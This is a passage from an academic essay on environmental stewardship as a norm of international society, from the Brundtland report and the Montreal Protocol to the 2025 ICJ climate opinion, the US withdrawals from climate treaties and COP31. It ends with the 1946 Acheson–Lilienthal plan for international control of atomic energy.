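States can join a treaty later without having signed it, so these numbers understate eventual membership. They do show that few governments before 1992 were ready to commit at the outset. The Law of the Sea is an exception, probably because it also settled rights to fish, oil and shipping routes.

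### Sustainable development

In 1983 the UN General Assembly called for a commission on the environment and development. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, chaired it, and most of its members came from developing countries. Its report, *Our Common Future* (1987), made "sustainable development" famous, although conservation organisations had used the phrase in 1980. The commission defined the term as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs".

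The definition changed the argument about growth. *The Compromise of Liberal Environmentalism* (Bernstein, 1997) contrasts the report with *The Limits to Growth*, which had doubted in 1972 that growth could continue for another hundred years. Brundtland's commission also accepted limits, but attributed them to the current state of technology and social organisation. People could improve both to make room for "a new era of economic growth". The commission estimated that world manufacturing output would have to rise five- to tenfold for developing countries to consume as much as industrialised ones.

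Environmentalism had sounded to finance ministers in Brasília or Delhi like a request to stay poor. Now growth was part of the remedy, much as Indira Gandhi had argued at Stockholm. Governments of rich countries benefited too, because they no longer had to ask voters to consume less. But "sustainable development" was a vague phrase, and according to Bernstein, writers had produced as many as 40 definitions of it by 1992. The vagueness made the idea easy to accept, but also let governments describe almost any policy as sustainable.

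Robertua and Bainus also credit three disasters with changing minds in developing countries: the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Bhopal seems the most likely to have had that effect, since it killed thousands of people in India, while the other two happened in the Soviet Union and Alaska.

### The ozone layer, from hypothesis to hole

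In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and not very toxic. Their stability is also the problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, a form of oxygen that shields life on the ground from most of that light:

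Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the process, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden nonetheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s. As with the wider environmental norm, these governments accepted a duty at home and then asked others to do the same. They wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own producers little.

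The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left that dispute open. It was a framework convention, in which states agree that a problem exists and set up a procedure, leaving specific obligations to later protocols. The parties promised to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", which they did not specify. The UN's meteorological agency, in a report for the convention's fortieth anniversary, credited it with recognising ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO 2025).

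Two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the spring ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. No model had predicted anything like it. This "ozone hole" probably influenced the treaty that followed mainly by keeping the public worried. Scientists could not yet explain it, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had largely set it aside for that reason. In the autumn of 1987, research flights over Antarctica confirmed the role of chlorine, but the results came out just after governments had signed.

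### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of halons, which were common in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their cuts for ten years.

The negotiators worried that companies would move production to countries outside the treaty, so they banned parties from importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost suppliers and customers. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to act alone.

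The Montreal Protocol also lets its parties vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals already on its list, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. This is unusual, because a state ordinarily has to ratify a new obligation before it applies. Governments gave up some sovereignty by agreeing to this, though only over a short list of chemicals.

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000 and to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which those countries would cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. They budgeted US$160 million for the first three years, or US$240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In Copenhagen in late 1992, the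 parties brought the CFC deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

The Fund still operates. The parties agreed in November 2026 on a budget of US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. Nearly half of that is unspent money from earlier budgets.

Governments objected much more strongly when one state restricted trade on its own. Robertua and Bainus describe how Austria tried to discourage imports of tropical timber. In 1992 Indonesia and Malaysia attacked the policy as discriminatory and unilateral at the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and Austria dropped it. The ozone measures were in some ways harsher on outsiders, but states had negotiated them jointly, and any country could avoid them by joining the treaty.

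### Firms and substitutes

The chemical industry had spent much of the 1970s disputing the science. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. In March 1988, after a panel of scientists found that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

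One explanation is that the treaty suited DuPont, because substitutes would sell at higher prices and international limits would bind European competitors as well as American firms. Some European officials suspected this at the time. But in 1987 companies still lacked commercial replacements for most uses, and they sped up their research once the treaty guaranteed a market. The order of events suggests that DuPont feared regulation less because it knew roughly which chemicals might work, and that regulation then made those chemicals worth producing.

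Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Every state has now ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. CFCs last for decades, so the atmosphere recovers slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue,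 ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A new full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence for or against recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by average area in 48 years of monitoring, at about 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, a NASA-affiliated scientist, estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. The 2026 hole was also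 shallower than other large holes, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

Some problems remain. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research on ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Rising emissions of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties also discussed a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the levels scientists observe in the air. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

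### Why ozone moved faster

The protocol set binding cuts thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, but only two and a half years after the framework convention. Agreement came this quickly partly because a few companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs. Consumers could easily give up some of the products, such as spray cans, and manufacturers could redesign others, whereas coal and oil powered whole economies.

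The countries that had to act on ozone loss also expected to gain. It threatened the countries that produced most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, where many people had pale skin and were at particular risk of skin cancer. With acid rain, by contrast, much of the benefit of a cleaner British power station went to Scandinavia. The US government's own analysis found that the benefits to Americans of protecting the ozone layer would far exceed the costs. Ronald Reagan's administration was generally hostile to regulation but supported the treaty.

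The protocol's design also mattered, especially for China and India, which joined only after the parties had agreed on the Fund. But design was probably less important than cost. The 1992 climate convention also began as a framework for later protocols, with easier terms for developing countries, yet the agreements that followed it moved much more slowly. Ozone shows that states could impose strict environmental rules on themselves when those rules were cheap, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do when compliance was expensive.

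### Rio and differentiated responsibilities

The UN Conference on Environment and Development met in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 14 June 1992. Kopra counts representatives of 172 states, including 108 national leaders, compared with 113 countries and one foreign leader at Stockholm. About 2,400 people represented non-governmental organisations, and 17,000 attended a parallel forum. China and the Soviet Union were the two permanent members of the Security Council that had not adopted the Stockholm declaration. China's premier came to Rio, and Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's place at the UN, also took part.

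Governments adopted a declaration of 27 principles, a long programme of action called Agenda 21 and a statement on forests. They also opened the conventions on climate change and biological diversity for signature, and more than 150 governments signed each one at the conference. The climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Kopra points out that the negotiators did not define "dangerous".

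The Rio declaration also set out the terms of the bargain between rich and poor countries. Its Principle 7 gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state has a duty towards the global environment, but what each must do depends on how much it has contributed to the damage and on its money and technology. The ozone treaty had already applied much the same idea through its ten-year delay and its fund. The climate convention required all parties to report their emissions and draw up national programmes, but industrialised countries were to act first. These countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

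Both sides had reservations about Principle 7. Kopra notes that many developing countries were uneasy about accepting even a "common" responsibility. The United States stated for the record that the principle created no liability for it and did not lessen the responsibilities of developing countries. Both could agree to the principle because it gives two reasons why rich countries should do more. Developing countries could stress past damage, and the United States could stress its greater wealth and expertise. They did not settle who owed what, and climate negotiators returned to that dispute for decades.

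Almost all states accepted that they had an environmental duty, but they still disagreed about how far it should bind them. Kopra thinks the conference was large enough that its results can fairly be regarded as universal agreement among states. Robertua and Bainus overstate the agreement when they write that the tension between developed and developing countries had disappeared. The United States refused to sign the biodiversity convention. Malaysia and other countries with large forests resisted a binding forest treaty, so the conference produced only a non-binding statement on forests. Agenda 21, which Robertua and Bainus describe as ratified by all countries, was also a non-binding programme and required no ratification.

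### The precautionary principle

Under Principle 15 of the Rio declaration, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they are not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

The idea of precaution came largely from West German environmental law of the 1970s. Governments acted on a similar idea in Montreal, when they agreed to cut CFCs before anyone had explained the ozone hole, and the preamble to the Montreal Protocol refers to precautionary measures. At Rio precaution became a general rule, and the climate convention includes a version of it.

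The Rio wording is fairly weak. It removes one excuse for delay, but it does not require states to ban anything. Nor does it reverse the burden of proof, as some stronger versions do by requiring anyone who wants to carry out an activity to show that it is safe. A common objection to the stronger versions is that they can rule out every option, because banning a technology also has risks. Principle 15 mostly avoids this problem by requiring a serious threat and allowing governments to weigh costs. But governments can also delay action by disputing whether a threat is serious enough or a measure cheap enough.

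### Whether growth came before ecology

Bernstein argues that governments brought the environment into mainstream politics only by fitting it into a liberal economic order based on open markets and growth. He calls the result "liberal environmentalism". The background report for Stockholm, *Only One Earth*, had called for "loyalty to the Earth" and for the wealthy to consume much less. By 1992 the accepted view was that environmental protection, growth and free trade supported one another.

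The Rio declaration supports his view. Under Principle 12, states should promote an open international economic system that leads to growth, and should avoid unilateral trade measures of the kind Austria had tried. Principle 2 repeats Stockholm's Principle 21 but adds the words "and developmental", so that states may exploit their resources under their own environmental and developmental policies.

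Bernstein also tested whether scientists' ideas about ecology explain this outcome and concluded that they do not. He argues that a new idea succeeds when it has a legitimate source, fits the existing international order and matches what important actors see as their interests. Kopra credits scientists with making climate change an international issue. The two claims are compatible, since scientists can put a problem on the agenda without deciding which responses governments find acceptable.

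The criticism accurately describes what states agreed to, but it is less convincing as an argument that they should have held out for something more ambitious. Developing countries would hardly have accepted a duty that required them to give up growth, and Bernstein himself says the compromise gave environmental concerns more prominence. In English School terms, the market, an older primary institution, had shaped the new norm more than the norm had yet shaped the market. The ozone treaty is a partial exception because governments restricted trade to eliminate a profitable range of products, though it did not require any country to accept slower growth.

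### The first two tests in 1992

The first test is whether states generally accept the value, and by 1992 they did. Falkner and Buzan regard stewardship as a norm of the whole international society, and attendance at Rio supports this view. The commitment was no longer mainly a concern of rich democracies, as it might have seemed in 1972, and the climate convention justified it in international terms by describing climate change as "a common concern of humankind". But states generally accepted only the core idea that they have a duty to protect the environment. They had not agreed on how to balance this duty against growth or divide the costs, and signatures cannot show how many governments meant to keep their promises.

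The second test is whether states have built secondary institutions around the value. It is easier to apply, and states had clearly passed it by 1992, with treaties on wildlife, air pollution, waste and the ozone layer, as well as UNEP and the Multilateral Fund. These institutions varied greatly in quality. Only the ozone regime combined steep cuts for nearly all the main producers with trade restrictions against non-members and money for poorer members. UNEP depended on voluntary contributions, and neither of the conventions opened at Rio had come into force by the end of 1992.

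## How deep the environmental duty goes, 1992 to 2026

By 1992 states had passed the first two tests. It is harder to show that the duty has become part of the make-up and conduct of states, or that it has changed how they practise older institutions such as sovereignty and the market. Climate change is the most revealing case because almost everything in a modern economy emits greenhouse gases, so a government that takes the duty seriously has to spend money and upset powerful industries.

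### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding limits on emissions, whereas the climate convention had set only a non-binding aim. Industrialised countries were to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own target, such as a cut of 8% for the European Community and 7% for the United States. Developing countries had no limits, in line with the Rio principle of differentiated responsibilities.

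The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0, in July 1997, against any agreement that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose far above its limit, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the following period, but it could avoid this by leaving the protocol first.

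The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from abroad. Russia and Ukraine met theirs easily because much of their industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, emissions grew fastest in countries without limits, and China became the world's largest emitter in 2006.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on what should follow Kyoto. Falkner's *What is the role of great powers in the international politics of climate change?* (2022) recounts how the EU and some developing countries pressed for binding targets but failed to get them. The conference was close to collapse when Barack Obama and the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China negotiated a voluntary accord. Their secrecy angered other governments, and the conference only took note of the result. But the accord introduced the method that governments adopted in Paris six years later,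 in which each country sets its own pledge.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Every party must submit a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and the parties expect each new pledge to go further than the last. The agreement does not oblige a country to achieve its pledge. In the last hours of the talks, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. They insisted on changing it to "should", because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent.

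| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who limits emissions | Industrialised countries | Countries that choose to | All parties |
| Who sets the limit | Negotiators, jointly | Each government | Each government |
| What is legally binding | The limit itself | Nothing | Submitting a pledge every five years, taking measures towards it and reporting on progress |
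| Consequence of missing it | Shortfall plus 30% in the next period | None | A committee can advise but not punish |

Global emissions have kept rising. The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, estimates that fossil fuels and cement production released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up from about 23 billion in 1990. China emits roughly a third of this and the United States about an eighth. UNEP put emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2024 at the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3% more than the year before.

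The pledges may have made some difference. In 2025 UNEP projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, but governments had subsidised both partly to protect the climate, so it is hard to say how much the agreement itself achieved. Current policies would still miss the Paris goal by a wide margin.

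### Laws, ministries and conduct

Environmental duties are now a normal part of how governments are organised. UNEP found that by 2017, 176 countries had framework laws on the environment and 164 had a cabinet-level body responsible for it. About 150 constitutions mentioned environmental protection or a right to a healthy environment. In July 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised such a right by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including China's and Russia's. A newly independent state today would set up an environment ministry almost automatically.

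Falkner told E-International Relations that states feel obliged to take part in environmental negotiations but less obliged to carry out what they agree. He called environmental multilateralism "more a procedural than substantive norm". The Paris Agreement fits this description closely, since most of its binding duties concern procedure. States follow even the procedure rather loosely. More than nine in ten parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, although most submitted one later.

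Falkner also pointed out that a state that fails to protect the environment faces criticism, but other states do not question its right to belong to international society. In 1974, by contrast, the General Assembly barred South Africa's delegation from its sessions because of apartheid. No state has faced anything similar over its emissions. So the third test gives a mixed result. The duty has become part of what a state normally looks like, but it has much less influence on what a state does when the costs are high.

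### Effects on older institutions

For the fourth test, Falkner compares the effects of environmental stewardship on the older primary institutions. It suited diplomacy and international law, and both expanded. Climate negotiators now meet every year, and treaties have added new subjects to international law. Stewardship had little or no effect on war, the balance of power, great power management or nationalism.

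Falkner finds that stewardship challenged sovereignty, territoriality, the market and developmentalism (the expectation that states should pursue economic growth). It had to accommodate all four to become established, but it also weakened the strictest readings of sovereignty and territoriality. A power station in Poland or a cattle ranch in the Amazon was once purely a domestic matter, whereas governments now report their emissions to one another and foreign experts review the reports. Even so, governments kept a good deal of sovereignty in the Paris Agreement by having each state set its own pledge.

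The market has changed somewhat since Austria gave up its timber measures in 1992. *Environmental Stewardship between Consolidation and Contestation* (Falkner 2021) describes how governments inserted environmental norms into economic agreements, against considerable resistance. In one well-known dispute, four Asian countries complained to the World Trade Organization about a US ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's judges found that the US had applied the ban unfairly, but accepted that conserving turtles could justify a trade restriction. In 2001 they upheld a revised version. The EU has gone further and now charges importers for the emissions from making products such as steel and cement. Many developing countries object to this as a unilateral trade measure, much as Indonesia and Malaysia objected to Austria's policy.

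The environmental duty has changed little about how armed forces operate. States have prohibited severe and lasting environmental damage in wartime since the 1970s, but the ban has rarely restrained an army. Kyoto's rules exempted some military emissions from national totals, and under the Paris Agreement reporting military emissions is largely voluntary in practice.

On this evidence, stewardship partly passes the fourth test. It has altered several institutions in minor ways but, unlike nationalism, has not displaced an older basis of political legitimacy. Falkner himself describes a "certain reinterpretation" of sovereign statehood that falls short of a fundamental transformation.

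### Why the great powers accept no special duty

The permanent members of the Security Council are supposed to help keep the peace in return for their veto. In *The absence of great power responsibility in global environmental politics* (2020), Bernstein argued that no similar arrangement exists for the environment, although several major theories of international relations would lead one to expect it.

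He explains the gap partly by a mismatch between the great powers of world politics and the countries with the most power over the environment. Brazil, for instance, controls much of the Amazon rainforest but has no permanent seat on the Security Council. Evidence that environmental damage threatens international order is also weak, and nobody has offered great powers special rights in return for preventing it. States instead divided environmental duties between rich and poor countries, a division that has become less distinct over time.

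Buzan and Falkner (2023), in *La responsabilidad ambiental de las grandes potencias internacionales*, an extract from a book they edited in 2022, largely share this diagnosis but think governments could change the situation. They start by noting that environmental power is concentrated, with ten emitters producing two-thirds of all greenhouse gases and five countries holding three-quarters of the world's coal reserves. They distinguish the power to damage the environment from the power to protect it. A large polluter has a near-veto in negotiations because no agreement can work without it. The EU, by contrast, has lost influence as it has cut its emissions, since other governments need less from it.

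None of these powers has led consistently. The United States did much to start environmental diplomacy in the 1970s and 1980s but later put economic competitiveness first. China wants to look like a responsible great power, but it has kept its status as a developing country, which gives it more freedom over its emissions. Falkner has called the climate powers "great irresponsibles", a phrase he borrowed from Hedley Bull.

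Buzan and Falkner think great powers might accept more responsibility if they came to see climate change as a threat to international security. The Security Council has debated the subject several times since 2007, with support from the EU and small island states. Russia and China have opposed giving it a formal role, and in December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have done so. Most governments now mention climate change in their security plans, but none has responded with anything like emergency measures.

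Buzan and Falkner mainly propose a small forum, either a G6 of environmental great powers or a G10 of the largest emitters, with some rotating seats for other countries. India, Brazil and the EU would gain a status they lack on the Security Council and accept heavier duties in return. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control during the Cold War, so rivalry need not prevent cooperation on a specific problem.

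The proposal addresses Bernstein's point about missing rights, but it is unclear whether the rights it offers are worth much. Buzan and Falkner concede that even a veto would be small compensation for rapid cuts in emissions. Developing countries have also consistently resisted small clubs within the climate talks, as the anger at Copenhagen showed. The forum would also need the United States, whose government has since turned against climate agreements.

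### Whether governments believe in the duty

A more basic objection is that stewardship is not a primary institution at all. Wilson wants evidence from diplomats before anything is added to the list of primary institutions. He asks why stewardship should qualify if international peace and security does not, since that is also an established aim with its own rules and organisations. He suspects that interviews might show diplomats thinking mainly about organisations and treaties, which would cast doubt on the whole concept of primary institutions and not only on stewardship's place among them.

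Basu Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism*, replies that diplomats use abstractions too, since they could hardly talk to one another without a shared idea of what sovereignty or international law means. He thinks interviews would enrich the study of primary institutions but would not replace the concept. This is a fair defence of treating sovereignty and diplomacy as primary institutions, but it does not show that diplomats think of environmental care in the same way.

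The best evidence of how deep the environmental duty goes comes from a case at the International Court of Justice. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, at Vanuatu's urging, asked the court what duties states have to protect the climate and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. It also asked about the consequences for "present and future generations" (United Nations, 2025). At the hearings in December 2024, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) describes the participation as record-breaking.

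In its unanimous opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court found that states have duties under both the climate treaties and customary international law. Customary law consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. A finding that a customary duty exists is therefore partly a finding about what governments believe, which is the evidence Wilson asks for.

The customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment descends from the second half of Principle 21. The Court held that this duty covers greenhouse gases. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a UN information office, notes that the duty therefore binds every state, including those that have not joined the climate treaties. States owe it to the international community as a whole, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, so a country can object to a breach without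 showing special damage to itself.

The judges also limited the freedom that governments had kept in the Paris Agreement. According to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an article from Earth.Org, a state must prepare its pledge with due diligence, so that the pledges together can limit warming to 1.5°C. The Court added that a state may act unlawfully if it fails to take appropriate action on emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. The opinion gives the Paris Agreement more substance than its text alone suggests. It is advisory, so no government has to obey it, but national courts and negotiators can rely on it.

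The hearings are imperfect evidence of belief because governments spoke through lawyers and had interests to protect. Wilson also warns that people in diplomacy often say one thing and think another. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some of the largest emitters claimed the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties. The Court disagreed, but these governments were still arguing for a narrower duty rather than claiming to have none. The case is good evidence that governments accept a legal duty to avoid harming the climate, and weaker evidence that they accept the broader ethic of care in Falkner's definition.

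### Whether international order requires it

Basu Mellish raises a different difficulty. He counts only the four things international order needs: states must recognise one another as legitimate, communicate and reach agreements, exchange goods and ideas, and manage relations among the great powers. The institutions that meet these needs can change over time. For example, China once received tribute from smaller states whose rulers it recognised, whereas states today recognise one another as equals.

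Environmental protection is not among the four. Basu Mellish treats climate agreements as a new and more cooperative form of great power management, because a proposal needs the support of the United States, the EU and China to succeed, and to a lesser extent that of Brazil, India and Russia. On this view, stewardship is something great powers now manage, and it has no separate place in the structure of international society.

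One reply to Basu Mellish is that his test measures whether a norm is necessary for coexistence, rather than how deep it goes. On Falkner's account, states did not adopt stewardship to keep order, so we would expect it to fail that test. Human rights do not have their own category in Basu Mellish's scheme either, yet they have changed what governments can openly justify. Falkner and Buzan suggested that stewardship might be an early sign of a "more functional turn" in the priorities of international society, meaning more attention to common problems. A test of the minimum conditions for coexistence would tend to miss such a change.

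Basu Mellish's classification also conflicts with the evidence on great powers. Bernstein, Buzan and Falkner all find that the largest emitters have declined to manage the climate in any formal way. These states can block agreements, but that does not amount to managing the climate. Basu Mellish's scheme may offer a better place for stewardship, because it also includes domestic primary institutions, the norms that determine what makes a government legitimate at home. The spread of environment ministries and constitutional rights fits fairly well there.

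Stewardship could also become necessary later. Falkner thinks that severe warming would force states to rethink sovereignty, territory and the balance of power. It might persuade them that they face a shared threat, or set them against one another over scarce resources. If international order came to depend on a stable climate, Basu Mellish would have reason to add a category. For now, his objection is a good reason not to rank stewardship with sovereignty or diplomacy, but it does not show that the norm is shallow or temporary.

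### The American withdrawals

Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He had also withdrawn the country in his first term, and Joe Biden had rejoined in 2021. In 2025 the government went further, cancelling pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which supports projects in developing countries, and leaving the board of a fund for countries that suffer climate damage.

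On 7 January 2026 Trump directed the government to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention, the IPCC and the conservation body IUCN. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still legally a party in early December 2026. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without another Senate vote.

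These exits differ in meaning. In the January 2025 order to leave the Paris Agreement, the US government objected to agreements that burden the American economy, but also said that the country should play a leading role in protecting the environment. Taken alone, the order reads as a rejection of one treaty by a government that still accepts the duty behind it. Cost is a much weaker reason for leaving the 1992 convention, because the convention requires little beyond reporting, national programmes and some financial help for poorer countries.

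Trump's words and domestic policy also point to a deeper rejection. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which federal climate regulation depended. In October 2025 the United States also threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against governments that supported a charge on shipping emissions, and the decision was postponed for a year.

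In Friedner Parrat's terms, the American government has withdrawn its consent, but only from the duty to protect the climate, which Buzan listed in 2004 as a derivative of stewardship. The directive of January 2026 did not withdraw the United States from the Montreal Protocol or the endangered species convention, and Trump regularly says that he wants clean air and clean water. The country is also divided over climate, and about two dozen state governors belong to an alliance that still works towards the Paris goals.

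The United States also remains bound by customary law after leaving the treaties. The Court found that a state outside the treaties that does not cooperate with the members must itself show that its policies satisfy the customary duty. No court can force the United States to do so, but other governments now have a clear legal basis for criticizing it.

### The summits in Belém and Antalya

One state's withdrawal leads to the norm's decay if others follow, but no other party left the Paris Agreement in 2025. That September, China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought this too little, but the promise suggests that China was not preparing to abandon the norm.

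The summits have gone less well. In Dubai in 2023, governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. At Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted a plan for that transition, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. The United States sent no official delegation to Belém.

The next summit, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall political agreement. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, calls it the longest UN climate conference ever and blames the lack of agreement on divisions over fossil fuels, money and how to make the transition fair.

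Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. By their account, many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its weakness on finance, but not with this addition. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, a campaign group that generally sides with developing countries, and European negotiators would no doubt describe the breakdown differently. But even in this account, neither side denied having the duty, and they argued over what it requires and who should pay for it.

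Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that, according to the conference presidency, governments agreed on 36 agenda items. They approved more work on climate finance and on indicators for adaptation, and decided that the Adaptation Fund, created under the Kyoto Protocol, will serve only the Paris Agreement. They failed to agree on a programme for cutting emissions faster and on guidance for future national pledges. The rules automatically put both items on next year's agenda. This outcome fits Falkner's description of a norm that is stronger on procedure than on substance.

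The evidence up to late 2026 therefore points to one very powerful state withdrawing its consent to the climate part of the duty, and not to the decay of environmental stewardship as a whole. Most other governments still attend, submit pledges and defend the principle, though their emissions show that the practice has always been weak. That weakness makes decay harder to detect, because a government could quietly give up on its pledges and still send a delegation. A change in the excuses governments give for missing their targets would be a clearer warning. They still usually plead cost, poverty or other countries' inaction, all of which assume that the duty exists.

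## Attempts to make dangerous technology a shared duty, 1945 to 2022

Principle 21 of the Stockholm declaration makes a state responsible for a leaking reactor on its territory, just as it does for a smoky power station. A duty of care over dangerous technology would have to go further, because bombs and engineered germs threaten much more than the environment. It might mainly require every state to keep dangerous technology under its jurisdiction, whoever owns it, from seriously harming other states or humanity. It would also cover future inventions. Between 1945 and 2022 states instead negotiated over one technology at a time, usually with their own security in mind.

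### The plan of 1946

In November 1945, three months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. To prepare for it, the US State Department commissioned a report from five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw the work and the consultants' chairman.

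The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the popular idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve much the same process for most of the way, so neighbours would have to trust a country's promise to stop short of a bomb. Inspection could not replace that trust. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and nobody could search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Suspicion would also grow, because a government that feared a rival was cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

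The consultants proposed to remove the rivalry by putting the dangerous work under international control. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence. The consultants thought this was feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so the agency would have only one substance to control. Inspection would also be simpler, since any country caught mining uranium for itself would be in breach, whatever its intentions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the agency would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

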